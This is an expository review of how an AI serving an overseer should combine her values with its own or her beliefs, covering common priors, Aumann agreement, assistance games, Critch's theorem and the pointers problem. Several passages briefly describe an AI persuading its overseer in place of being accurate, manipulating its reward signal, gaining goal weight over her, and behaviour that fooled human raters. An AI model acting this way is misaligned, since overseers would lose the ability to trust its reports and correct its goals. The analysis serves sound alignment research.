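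The AI could also assume that some things are worth the same to her whatever happens. If it assumes this about money, it can offer her a choice between $1 if the plan would work and $1 if it would fail. Ann is indifferent, so the AI correctly infers that she gives the plan a 50% chance. Beth is also indifferent, but only because a dollar is worth twice as much to her if the plan would fail, so the AI wrongly infers the same about her. The assumption is reasonable for small prizes and plans that don't affect her much. It is least reliable for plans that could change her life, where the AI most needs to get her values right.

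*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) avoids this assumption by adding a second question, whose answer doesn't matter to the person once the first is settled. The check can serve as this second question if the overseer cares about its result only as a sign of whether the plan would work. The AI offers her bets that pay only if the plan would work, and finds that she treats a bet on a "good" result like a 90% chance of winning. How much she values money doesn't affect this figure, because all of these bets pay only if the plan would work. Bets that pay only if the plan would fail show in the same way that she gives a "good" result a 20% chance in that case. According to Tsakas, such conditional beliefs are enough to recover her beliefs about the original question. In this example, if she knows that 55% of all checks come out "good", she must give the plan a 50% chance of working,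 since only that fits: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

Her choices also reveal more if she can influence what happens. Suppose Ann can prepare for the plan, which raises its chance of success to 60% without changing how much she values the results. Success now contributes +60 to the score and failure −80. To get these contributions with Beth's values, she would have to give success an 80% chance and failure a 27% chance, which add up to more than 100%, so the AI can rule out Beth's values. Baccelli reports that decision theorists have commonly thought beliefs can be recovered from choices only when the person has such influence, but argues that they can sometimes be recovered without it if the person doesn't maximise expected utility.

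These methods make the mixed rule workable for plans that resemble ones the overseer has dealt with before. They help much less with the distant Omegas, where there are no frequencies to count and nothing she can influence. Demski's doubt about whether the overseer's values exist apart from her beliefs is hardest to dismiss in those cases.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

Ann and Beth both choose well given what they want and believe. A different problem arises when the AI doesn't know how rational the overseer is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. They assume the AI already knows what she would do in every situation, and prove that any reward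 function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

A third overseer, Cara, gives the plan a 50% chance of success, as Ann does, but has the opposite values, −100 for success and +200 for failure, so trying it is worth +50 to her. But Cara always does whatever is worst by her own standards, so she refuses the plan, and she behaves exactly like Ann in every other situation too. If the AI mistakes Ann for Cara, it will carry out the plan under the overseer-belief rule, although Ann values it at −50.

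Cara is absurd, and one would expect an AI that prefers simple explanations to rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it wouldn't. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. To get from Ann to Cara, the program only has to reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it again, which takes very little code. Some other bad explanations are simpler still:

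- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave this way.
- She hates everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these needs little more than a record of her behaviour. A sensible account must also include the size of her biases. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what those people wanted from how the digits misled them has to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the bad explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

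People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest giving some to an AI. Even a weak assumption that people seldom act directly against their own interests would count strongly against Cara, but it would not help distinguish Ann from Beth, because both are fully rational.

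The overseer-belief rule avoids the ambiguity between Ann and Beth, because both would want the same thing from the AI, but not the one between Ann and Cara, who would want opposite things. As Demski acknowledged, an AI following this rule also has to decide which of the overseer's apparent beliefs are errors. Suppose Ann sees a "good" result and raises her probability from 50% to only 60%. She may think the check is as informative as described and have failed to update enough, in which case her own beliefs imply 82% and trying the plan scores about +45. Or she may think "good" is only one and a half times as likely for a plan that works, in which case 60% is correct and trying the plan scores −20.

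Asking an overseer may not settle whether her values can be separated from her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Demski replies that an AI should treat errors and beliefs differently. It makes sense to discard a choice the overseer made out of short-sightedness, because she didn't really want it. He sees no similar reason to separate her beliefs from her values and discard only the beliefs. This is persuasive for beliefs she would still hold after thinking them through. But if she holds a belief only because of a mistake, discarding the mistake means discarding the belief, and the AI then needs some standard of good reasoning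 to decide what replaces it.

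## What changes when the overseer and the AI do not share a prior

An overseer and her AI can disagree about a plan even if neither has made a mistake. The AI may have seen evidence that she hasn't, or it may have started from a different prior. She has good reason to want it to use its own beliefs if it has seen more evidence, but she may have none if only its prior differs. When an AI reports that a plan is 90% likely to work, the figure doesn't show how much of its confidence comes from the extra evidence and how much from its prior.

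### Better evidence or a different start

With the accuracy figures used so far, a "good" result from the check on the plan multiplies the odds of success by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and a "bad" result divides them by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. These factors are the same for anyone who accepts the accuracy figures, whatever their prior. The overseer's prior is 50%. The table shows three AIs that use the same check but have different priors.

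| AI's prior | After "good" | After "bad" | Policy it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 11% | Try the plan only after "good" |
| 2/3 | 90% | 20% | Try the plan only after "good" |
| 95% | 99% | 70% | Try the plan either way |

The AI in the top row differs from the overseer only in having seen the result. If she saw it too, she would also reach 82%. The next AI's 90% is partly due to its prior, but this does no harm, because 82% and 90% are both above the break-even point of two-thirds. Any AI with a prior between about 31% and 94% would follow the check, as she wants it to.

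The last AI would not, because after a "bad" result it is still 70% sure of the plan, so it goes ahead and expects to gain about 11. The overseer would not try the plan on the same evidence. The check has no value to this AI, since it would try the plan even after a "bad" result. Under its prior, always trying the plan scores 85 and trying it only after a "good" result scores 83.5. Under the overseer's prior, only the second policy is worth following. She agrees with how the AI interprets the check and disagrees only with its prior.

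An AI could avoid part of this problem by reporting how far the evidence moved it. To reach 90% from a prior of 50%, it needs evidence that favours success by 9 to 1. From two-thirds it needs 4.5 to 1, and from 90% it needs no evidence. If the overseer knows the ratio, she can apply it to her own even odds, which gives her 90%, 82% or 50% respectively. But this only works if she accepts the ratio. If she thinks the check is no more informative than a coin toss, she will use a ratio of 1 instead of 4.5. A full prior includes beliefs about what each possible piece of evidence would show, so two people who both give the plan 50% do not share a prior if they disagree about the check.

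### What a common prior guarantees

If the overseer and the AI have a common prior, P_H and P_R are the same function before either sees any evidence. The sums for the overseer-belief rule and the mixed rule are then identical, so both rules choose the same policy. Once the AI has learned something, its probabilities are the ones the overseer would hold if she had seen the same evidence and reasoned correctly. If the AI has also seen everything she has, it is in the same position as her own better-informed later self, and she can totally trust it.

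This guarantee covers policies chosen in advance. An AI that shares the overseer's prior can still depart from the policy she wants if it chooses each act by its latest beliefs. In Omega's coin game, for example, both would favour a policy of paying on tails before the toss, but the AI would refuse once it saw tails. The check on the plan doesn't create this conflict, because what the AI does after a "good" result does not affect what happens after a "bad" one.

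The same distinction separates Demski's examples. In the pi version of Omega's game, he counts the million digits that the AI has in memory as part of its prior. If we instead counted them as evidence and gave the AI the overseer's prior, an updateless AI would choose its policy as if it hadn't seen the digits, and would pay. The AI's choice can therefore depend on what its designers count as prior and what they count as evidence. For the plan that the overseer doesn't trust, *Policy Alignment* stipulates that the AI's prior is neither more nor less knowledgeable than hers, just very different on some issues, and that the plan has no interesting consequences in situations that didn't come up. Changing what counts as evidence wouldn't help here, because the AI has no extra knowledge to reclassify.

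### Agreeing to disagree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if honest, rational Bayesian agents start from common priors and their opinions on a topic are common knowledge, those opinions must be equal (as summarized by Scott Aaronson in ECCC's *Reports tagged with common priors*). Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

In the proof, each party's evidence sorts the possible worlds into groups, and the party can't tell apart the worlds within a group. Suppose it were common knowledge that the AI gives the plan an 82% chance of success and the overseer gives it 50%. Then there would be a set of worlds, made up of whole groups of the AI's and also of whole groups of the overseer's, in which they always give these figures. The AI gives 82% in each of its groups, so the common prior's probability of success given that set must be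 82%. By the same reasoning, the overseer's groups make that probability 50%. It can't be both, so the two figures can't be common knowledge.

The overseer and the AI can come to agree on a probability that neither held before. Suppose the overseer runs one check and the AI runs another that is just as accurate and errs independently. The overseer's check comes out "bad", which lowers her probability that the plan is good to 11%. The AI's comes out "good", which raises its probability to 82%. When they exchange probabilities, each can work out the other's result. Both then start from even odds, multiply by 4.5 for the good result and divide by 8 for the bad one, which gives 36%. At that probability, neither wants to go ahead with the plan.

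If the AI's prior is 95% and the overseer knows this, the same conversation ends with her at 36% and the AI at 91%. Each knows the other's figure and the reasons for it, so neither can learn anything more from it. The AI's odds started at 19 times hers and will stay at that ratio however much evidence they share. More evidence can still bring them to the same decision. One further "bad" result would take her to 7% and the AI to 57%, both below the break-even point.

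So if an overseer and her AI openly continue to disagree, at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed. Their priors may differ, one of them may be dishonest or have reasoned badly, or the figures may not be common knowledge. She can't tell which from the disagreement alone, yet she should respond very differently to an AI that is lying than to one that reasons well from a different prior. In Demski's hardest case, where there is no time to test the plan, they may disagree only because they haven't finished talking.

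Even a long conversation might not prove that the overseer and the AI have different priors. Provided neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, some model with a common prior fits what each believes about the plan, what each believes about the other's beliefs, and so on up to any finite level. Only the whole infinite series of levels can settle whether their beliefs fit a common prior. In theory there is also an exact test, at least when the number of possible worlds is finite: their beliefs fit a common prior if and only if there is no bet between them that, as a matter of common knowledge, both expect to win.

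### The dispute in economics

Most economic models of people with different information assume a common prior. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists accepted that utilities are personal but in practice would not say the same of probabilities. Savage's theory does not support this distinction, because it derives utilities and probabilities separately for each person. The mixed rule makes the same distinction, since it keeps the overseer's utilities but replaces the overseer's probabilities with the AI's.

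Morris's question is harder to answer for a person and an AI than for two traders, who at least have similar brains and live in the same society. An AI's starting beliefs come from its design and training, and Savage's axioms don't require them to resemble its overseer's.

*Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, takes the opposing view, that rational agents must share a prior. It notes that most intellectuals think disagreement can be rational and are surprised to learn how often theory implies otherwise. Whether disagreement can be rational depends crucially on whether priors are shared, since it is easy to explain if they differ and very hard to defend if they don't. Someone who holds this view could ask the overseer why she should favor her own prior. She has it because of how she was born and brought up, and if she had been built as the AI was, she would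 have the AI's. Insisting on her own prior seems arbitrary unless she has some reason to think that her origins were more likely to produce an accurate one.

This argument has some force, but it doesn't fully justify the mixed rule to the overseer. She may well have such a reason, for instance if she knows the AI's designers trained it on plans that nearly always worked. If she finds she has none, then by her own beliefs about where priors come from, she should move towards the AI's prior, and an AI that follows the overseer-belief rule would take that into account.

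*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to show that models with different priors still have definite consequences. This responds to another worry among economists, that a model without common priors can explain anything. The plan gives a small example. As long as the overseer and the AI agree about the accuracy of the check, a "good" result has to raise both of their probabilities and leave the ratio between their odds unchanged. If the AI's confidence fell after a "good" result while the overseer's rose, the AI's 95% prior would not explain the difference.

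### Assistance games

The best-known mathematical model of an AI helping a person assumes that the two share a prior. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call such models assistance games. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. The robot has to infer the goal from the human's actions.

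*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a standard version of the model with a shared prior. The human and the robot both know P₀, a probability distribution over the initial state of the world and the human's goal. The human can therefore work out what the robot will conclude from each of her actions and choose actions that teach it. Both try to maximise the same expected reward, calculated with P₀ and one set of probabilities for how the world responds to their actions. The model has no separate priors P_H and P_R for the human and the robot, so it can't represent the disagreement that separates the overseer-belief rule from the mixed rule.

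The robot's starting belief about the goal can still lead it to pursue the wrong one. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, the two players are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and the human moves next. If she wants the first shape, her only good move is to put a block at the side. If she wants the second, the side and the top are equally good. An ordinary robot, which assumes that she acts as if working alone, doubles its odds on the first shape when it sees a block at the side. If it started out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, it still thinks the second more likely and finishes that one. A block on top would lead to the same result, so a human who wants the first shape has no move that will stop the robot from building the second.

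Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this problem with a robot that expects the human to be communicating her goal. A human who wanted the second shape would put her block on top to make that clear, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the first. In their class of games, one such exchange is enough for the robot to identify the goal, whatever it believed beforehand. This works for goals because the human knows her own goal and only has to communicate it, whereas an overseer who disagrees with her AI about whether a plan will work doesn't know whether it will.

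In assistance games, the human is usually the informed party, which is the reverse of the case where an AI has better beliefs than its overseer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls the human "the informed agent" and the assistant "the uninformed agent". The human sees a state hidden from the assistant, such as her current preference, and the assistant sees only her action and the reward that follows. The algorithms need no prior over her preferences because the pair plays many rounds. They earn at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play goes on. Because this guarantee relies on repeated play, it doesn't help with a plan that the AI can try only once.

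*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models assistance as a signalling game. The human knows her utilities and signals them through her choices, and the prior over her utilities is common knowledge. The paper comes closer to the reverse case, where the robot knows something the human doesn't, because its robot can recommend acts she wouldn't have found herself. In the paper's example, the robot helps a shop worker decide whether to refund a customer who may be lying about a faulty product.

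The robot learns how highly she values each act as a whole. In Savage's theory, that value combines her probabilities with her tastes, and Benavoli and colleagues deliberately don't separate them. If she tends to believe customers, she will value immediate refunds highly, and the robot will adopt that belief along with her tastes. Such an assistant in effect follows the overseer-belief rule, but without the conditions that would let it act on what it knows and she doesn't.

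### Two overseers with different priors

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) drops the common prior and asks what a machine should do for two owners whose goals and beliefs differ. He looks for Pareto optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. Each owner judges a policy by her own expectation. Critch assumes that the owners' beliefs are common knowledge, so each has already had the chance to learn from the other and still disagrees.

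Call the owners 1 and 2. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂) for some pair of fixed weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is the first owner's expectation and E₂ the second's. Critch's theorem describes what such a policy does along the way. Suppose the machine has taken actions a and made observations o. It should choose its next action to maximise:

w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁(U₁ | o, a) + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂(U₂ | o, a)

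Here P₁(o | a) is the probability that the first owner assigned to those observations if the machine took those actions. Under this formula, the machine uses each owner's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner's utility function. It also gradually gives more weight to whichever owner better predicted what it would observe.

Critch proves this by imagining a hidden coin that determines which of the two owners is right about how the world works, and only that owner's utility function counts. The weighted sum is the expected utility of a single agent in this situation. The agent would treat each observation as evidence about the coin, and so give more weight to the utility function of the owner who had predicted that observation better.

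His example is a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. The robot could give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from splitting the cake in half.

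With equal starting weights of 0.5, a red tint changes the weights to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. If the weights were fixed, the robot would split the cake whenever Alice's share of the weight was between one-third and two-thirds. Otherwise it would give the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. Critch proves that at least one of the two would expect to do worse under any fixed-weight policy than under the bet.

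If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they give the same probability to everything the machine observes, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The formula then reduces to maximising the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ under their shared beliefs, which is the economist John Harsanyi's older rule for combining people's utilities. If both were 90% sure of red, the bet would be worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and with equal weights the robot would split the cake.

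The theorem is an argument against using the AI's beliefs on behalf of several people. Under the mixed rule, a robot that considers red and green equally likely and gives equal weight to its owners, Alice and Bob, would split the cake, though both would prefer the bet. But by the robot's probabilities, the bet is worth 15 to each of them, less than the 20 from splitting. The bet always produces a total of 30, compared with 40 from splitting. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because each expects the other to lose it, and one of them will end up with nothing.

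### An AI with beliefs and no stake

Critch's theorem requires the machine to use each person's own beliefs, but it does not support the overseer-belief rule in general. Both of his players have utility functions that the machine is supposed to serve, whereas the AI whose beliefs are at issue here does not. If we give the AI a weight of zero and the overseer a weight of one, the formula reduces to maximising E_H(U_H), which is the overseer-belief rule. This result follows directly from judging policies by her expectations, which Demski's proof already does, so it adds nothing to that proof.

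The theorem also doesn't determine how much the overseer should learn from the AI before she forms her expectations. Critch says that the assumption of common knowledge is critical, and that it is unrealistic when one player has seen things the other hasn't. He suggests that Alice might then give up some control over the machine in exchange for Bob's information. An overseer whose AI serves only her doesn't need to bargain this way, because she can have the AI share what it knows or approve a policy that uses that knowledge.

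Counting the AI as a second player with its own goals could eventually give those goals more weight than the overseer's. Suppose the AI's goals start with 1% of the weight and the overseer's with 99%. If the AI gave a 90% chance to each of eight observations, the overseer gave each of them 50%, and all eight occurred, the AI's weight relative to hers would grow by a factor of 1.8⁸, or about 110. Its goals would then count for slightly more than hers. The bargain might have looked fair to her when she made it, because she did not expect the AI to predict so much better than she could. An overseer who only wants better predictions should therefore use the AI's beliefs as evidence and give its goals no initial weight.

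### The cost of reaching agreement

If different priors cause the trouble, the overseer and the AI might try to talk until they agree. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how long such coordination takes and when it is feasible. The final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), measures the distance between two priors by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each possible state. An AI that gives the plan 95% is at a distance of 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 from an overseer who gives it 50%. The distance is one-third for an AI that starts at two-thirds, and zero for one that shares her prior.

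In Nayebi's procedure, the agents take turns announcing what they expect and use each announcement to rule out states. They continue until their beliefs fit some common prior, adopt that prior, and then use a method of Aaronson's to bring their expectations together. For two agents and one question, the number of messages grows at most in proportion to:

D + 1 / (ε²δ²)

D is the number of possible states, ε is how close the agents' expectations have to be, and δ is the chance of failure they will accept. If the answer depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, D is 2³⁰, or more than a billion. If ε and δ are both 5%, the other term is 160,000. The formula gives only a rate of growth, so these numbers don't predict how many messages the agents would send, but they show which term matters. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi said that D is usually exponentially large in practice. Agents who already have a common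 prior can skip the stage that produces the D term.

Nayebi also proves that some of this communication is unavoidable. For procedures that first establish a common prior, and in which each message shifts anyone's beliefs by at most a limited factor, the number of bits exchanged in the worst case grows at least in proportion to D times the distance between the priors, plus log(1/ε). The D term disappears when the priors are identical. This is one reason to prefer an AI whose starting beliefs are close to people's, as training on human writing might make them. For procedures in general, the proven minimum doesn't depend on D, so a method that needs fewer bits may exist.

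These results assume that messages keep ruling things out for as long as the agents disagree. After the two checks, the overseer at 36% and the AI at 91% are no longer in that position. Each has told the other everything it saw, and repeating the two figures would rule out nothing. To agree, they would need new evidence, or one of them would have to give up a prior that it had no reason of its own to abandon. (The AI might also try to talk her round, which raises questions about persuasion that message counts don't cover.)

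Other proposals don't need a common prior. In Nayebi's classification, assistance games assume one but debate does not. In debate, AIs argue against each other before a human judge. The method relies instead on the judge being able to verify the arguments correctly, which the overseer may be unable to do for a plan she doesn't understand.

Nayebi recommends that people settle on a small set of objectives instead of trying to agree with an AI about everything. Similarly, an overseer and an AI don't always need to agree closely on beliefs. Suppose a plan is worth carrying out if a certain claim is more than two-thirds likely to be true. An overseer who thinks the claim is 82% likely and an AI that thinks it is 99% likely are still far from agreeing, but they can go ahead with the plan without exchanging another message.

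## How values defined over human concepts apply in an AI's world model

So far, the overseer and the AI have used the same list of possible worlds and disagreed only about how likely each one is. Both rules need a shared list because their formulas sum over it. If the AI's model describes a world as an arrangement of particles and the overseer cares about happy people, someone has to determine which arrangements contain happy people before the mixed rule can be applied.

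In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what a person's concepts refer to in the world or in an AI's model of it. He chose the name because a concept such as "tree" feels like a pointer to something real to the person who has it. He thought this problem was the main conceptual obstacle to aligning AI.

### Valuing what nobody observes

Wentworth imagines an ideal reasoner who has a probabilistic model of the world and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Most of the variables in her model are latent, meaning that she infers them instead of observing them. For example, she infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches her eyes. Even with better reasoning, nobody could work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Her utility function mostly takes latent variables as inputs. She wants other people to be happy, and she cares about the light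 she sees only as evidence of whether they are.

She also wants what she values to be real, not just to have a high estimate of it. If a friend went missing ten years ago, she can want the friend to be living happily even if she will never find out. Or suppose she pays someone to engrave her name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. She would mind if they left her name off, even though nothing she saw afterwards would reveal it.

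She also doesn't need to think about everything she values. If her utility function is a sum with one term for each person, and a choice affects only one person, she can compare her options using that person's term alone. She can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever considering it, and an AI that watches her choices may learn nothing about how much she values it.

An AI that aimed at the overseer's estimates of how good each world is would pursue the wrong goal. Suppose it shows her pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, a mass killing is taking place in a remote country, but none of the pictures show it, so she ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. When a picture of a news broadcast shows graves, she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news.

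### The dilemma

To avoid this mistake, the AI has to find out what her concepts refer to. Some clearly refer to something. Trees form a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tells you about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice the pattern. Other concepts, such as perpetual motion machines, probably refer to nothing. Wentworth's main example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't merely want to believe that they are. It is unclear what an AI should do for her if there are no ghosts.

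The AI seems to have two options. It can use the overseer's world model, as the overseer-belief rule does, so that her utility function applies, but then it may predict badly. Or it can use its own model, as the mixed rule does, and predict better, but then her utility function may have nothing to apply to, leaving the AI with no utility function to maximise. Improving the AI doesn't solve this problem, because the faulty concepts are in the overseer's model, which the designers can't choose.

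### An agent that changes its own model

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies a similar problem for a single agent that replaces its own model with a better one. In one example, an agent whose model uses only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's account of what exists.

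An agent can avoid such a crisis if its goal concerns only its own sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about what an agent does to its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

He proposed translating the utility function instead. His method looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several old states with a probability for each. The value of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, which he writes as U∘φ. To find φ, the method also looks for a second map that leads from the old model to the new one, and tests the pair as follows:

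1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict what a given action would lead to.
3. Translate the prediction back and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.
4. Do the same starting from the old model, and also compare what the two models expect the sensors to show.

De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence.

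He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places to stand and then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best result from ten runs of a simple search was this map:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
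| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end is therefore still worth 1 to the agent and everywhere else is worth 0, as expected. But suppose the agent had instead valued standing in the third of the four places at 10. The new fourth place would then be worth 10 and the new third place about 5, though nothing in the agent's original goal makes 5 the right figure.

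The map depends only on the structure of the two models, not on what the agent wants. If designers used the method to translate an overseer's values, it would match her concept of happiness with whatever behaves most like it in the AI's model. This would give the mixed rule a utility function it could use. But the method always returns its best match, even if that match is poor. De Blanc called it ad hoc, defined it only for models with a finite number of states, and said it would take too much computation for large ones. He suggested finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

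### Depression and ghosts

Demski took up this question in his follow-up to Wentworth's post, using depression as an example. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Demski imagines that people want to eliminate depression but can't understand this more detailed account. Their AI can, but its model has no single variable for depression.

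The two models can imply different treatments. If a hidden condition causes both insomnia and low mood, a sleeping pill relieves one symptom but doesn't treat the condition. If poor sleep and low mood make each other worse, the same pill might relieve both. So people would benefit from the AI's model, but the AI needs to know what counts as success. Demski rules out having the AI convince people that depression has been cured, and he doesn't want it to fall back on their cruder model.

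Translating a concept like "depression" into an AI's world model is difficult because several translations can fit the way people ordinarily use the word. Suppose a patient has five symptoms, including low mood, each with a severity of 8 out of 10. One treatment lowers them all to 4, and another lowers four of them to 1 but leaves low mood at 8. If "depression" means the average severity, the second treatment is better, with an average of 2.4 rather than 4, but if it means low mood, the first is better. People don't need to decide which they mean as long as the symptoms rise and fall together.

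Demski also strengthened the ghost example. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts, among many other things, can stop worrying about them when she learns that they don't exist. So he imagines a society in which people's reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all rest on wanting to please their ancestors' ghosts. Even this might not cause trouble, because their beliefs may already imply how they would live without ghosts, and an AI could learn this from them. In his final version, they wouldn't know what to do if they stopped believing in ghosts, and they don't trust how they would react. They would want to think carefully, perhaps with help, before anyone treated that reaction as revealing their true values.

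Such cases may be rare. One commenter replied that most values don't depend on any one belief, so someone who learned there were no ghosts would still want to protect her family. Another pointed out that a person who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in with her neighbours, or because she likes incense. An AI could keep serving those wishes.

### Models the overseer would trust

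Wentworth treats the overseer's model and the AI's as two languages and looks for the most faithful translation between them. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, or that the overseer has reason to want the most faithful one. She wants less depression, and translating her own confused concept of it exactly might not be the best way to achieve that. He proposes that the AI instead use models that she believes track what she cares about. To show how she could come to believe this about a model she doesn't understand, he gives the example of a psychiatrist whose judgment you might trust above your own.

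Under this proposal, the overseer judges an AI's estimates by how well she believes they match the truth, not by how well they match her own. Suppose she thinks that 70% of her judgments about whether a patient is depressed are correct. One AI is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers. Another is right only 60% of the time but always persuades her to agree with it.

| | Matches the truth, by her beliefs | Matches her own judgment |
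|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 90% | 66% |
| Persuasive AI | 60% | 100% |

Designers will choose the accurate AI if they go by what the overseer believes about accuracy, but the persuasive one if they reward agreement with her.

The condition for total trust can express this because it applies to any quantity, including a latent variable such as the number of people who are depressed. The AI has to estimate that number, but its own model doesn't need a variable for depression. Since there may be no objective fact about who is depressed, Demski lets the overseer decide what would make one estimate more accurate than another. The overseer may even drop the concept and care about the symptoms directly. The proposal therefore belongs with the overseer-belief rule, because it uses her beliefs to decide which model the AI should rely on.

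Wentworth agreed that the overseer's preferences should determine what happens when a concept has no counterpart in the AI's world model. But he thought a general method could probably find counterparts when they exist, and he expected it to fail only occasionally. The method would report these failures instead of returning a wrong match. This would improve on de Blanc's method, which would label some state a ghost even if the model contained nothing like one. It would also narrow Wentworth's disagreement with Demski, whose proposal matters most in the cases where the method would report a failure.

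### Building the concepts into every hypothesis

In the review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy also noted that the problem closely resembles de Blanc's and suggested a different formal solution. Kosoy starts with a basic model that contains the concepts the overseer cares about but leaves many probabilities open. A function r gives the reward for each state of this basic model. Every hypothesis the AI considers has its own, more detailed states and a map ι from these to the basic states. The reward function for the detailed states is r∘ι, which gives each one the reward of the basic state it maps to.

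Suppose that in the basic model a person is either well or depressed, and a depressed person who receives treatment has between a 5% and a 95% chance of recovering each month. A month of being well has a reward of 1 and a month of depression has a reward of 0. One hypothesis is that depression is a single condition and treatment works 40% of the time. Here ι maps "has the condition" to "depressed". Another hypothesis is that there are five symptoms, each present or absent, which makes 32 combinations. Its ι might map the 16 combinations with at least three symptoms to "depressed" and the other 16 to "well". The AI can learn which hypothesis is correct, and the reward is defined either way.

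The map must also be consistent with how things change in the basic model. If the second hypothesis gave someone with all five symptoms only a 1% chance of dropping below three in a month of treatment, it would break the basic model's 5% limit, and the AI could not consider that hypothesis with this map.

This answers one part of the dilemma well. Every hypothesis in the overseer's prior uses her concepts, so her values no longer depend on a single false model. Kosoy intended the AI to use the overseer's prior, so the proposal is a version of the overseer-belief rule. If designers could attach similar maps to the AI's own hypotheses, the proposal would also give the mixed rule a well-defined utility function.

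But the basic model never changes. If the dead always survive as ghosts in that model, every hypothesis has to count something as a ghost. If the model allows for there being no ghosts, r has to assign a value to that outcome, and Demski's imagined believers don't know what that value is. The maps can also remain ambiguous. An otherwise identical hypothesis might count only the six combinations with four or more symptoms as depression. The two hypotheses predict the same observations, so the AI can't learn from observation which one captures what the overseer means.

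### Separating what happened from what she thinks happened

An overseer can have sound concepts and still misjudge particular cases. In a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rating videos of its behaviour. They sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was merely in front of the ball and looked as if it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that an AI could still learn from such a rating if it knew what the person believed. Someone who approves because she thinks the hand has grasped the ball shows that she values grasping.

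The theory describes behaviour by its features, such as whether a story is frightening or a piece of code has a security flaw. For each piece of behaviour, λ lists how strongly each feature is actually present. For each thing the overseer observes, ε lists how strongly she believes each feature is present. Her values are weights, one for each feature. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of each weight times the actual strength of its feature. Her rating is the same sum, calculated from her beliefs about those strengths.

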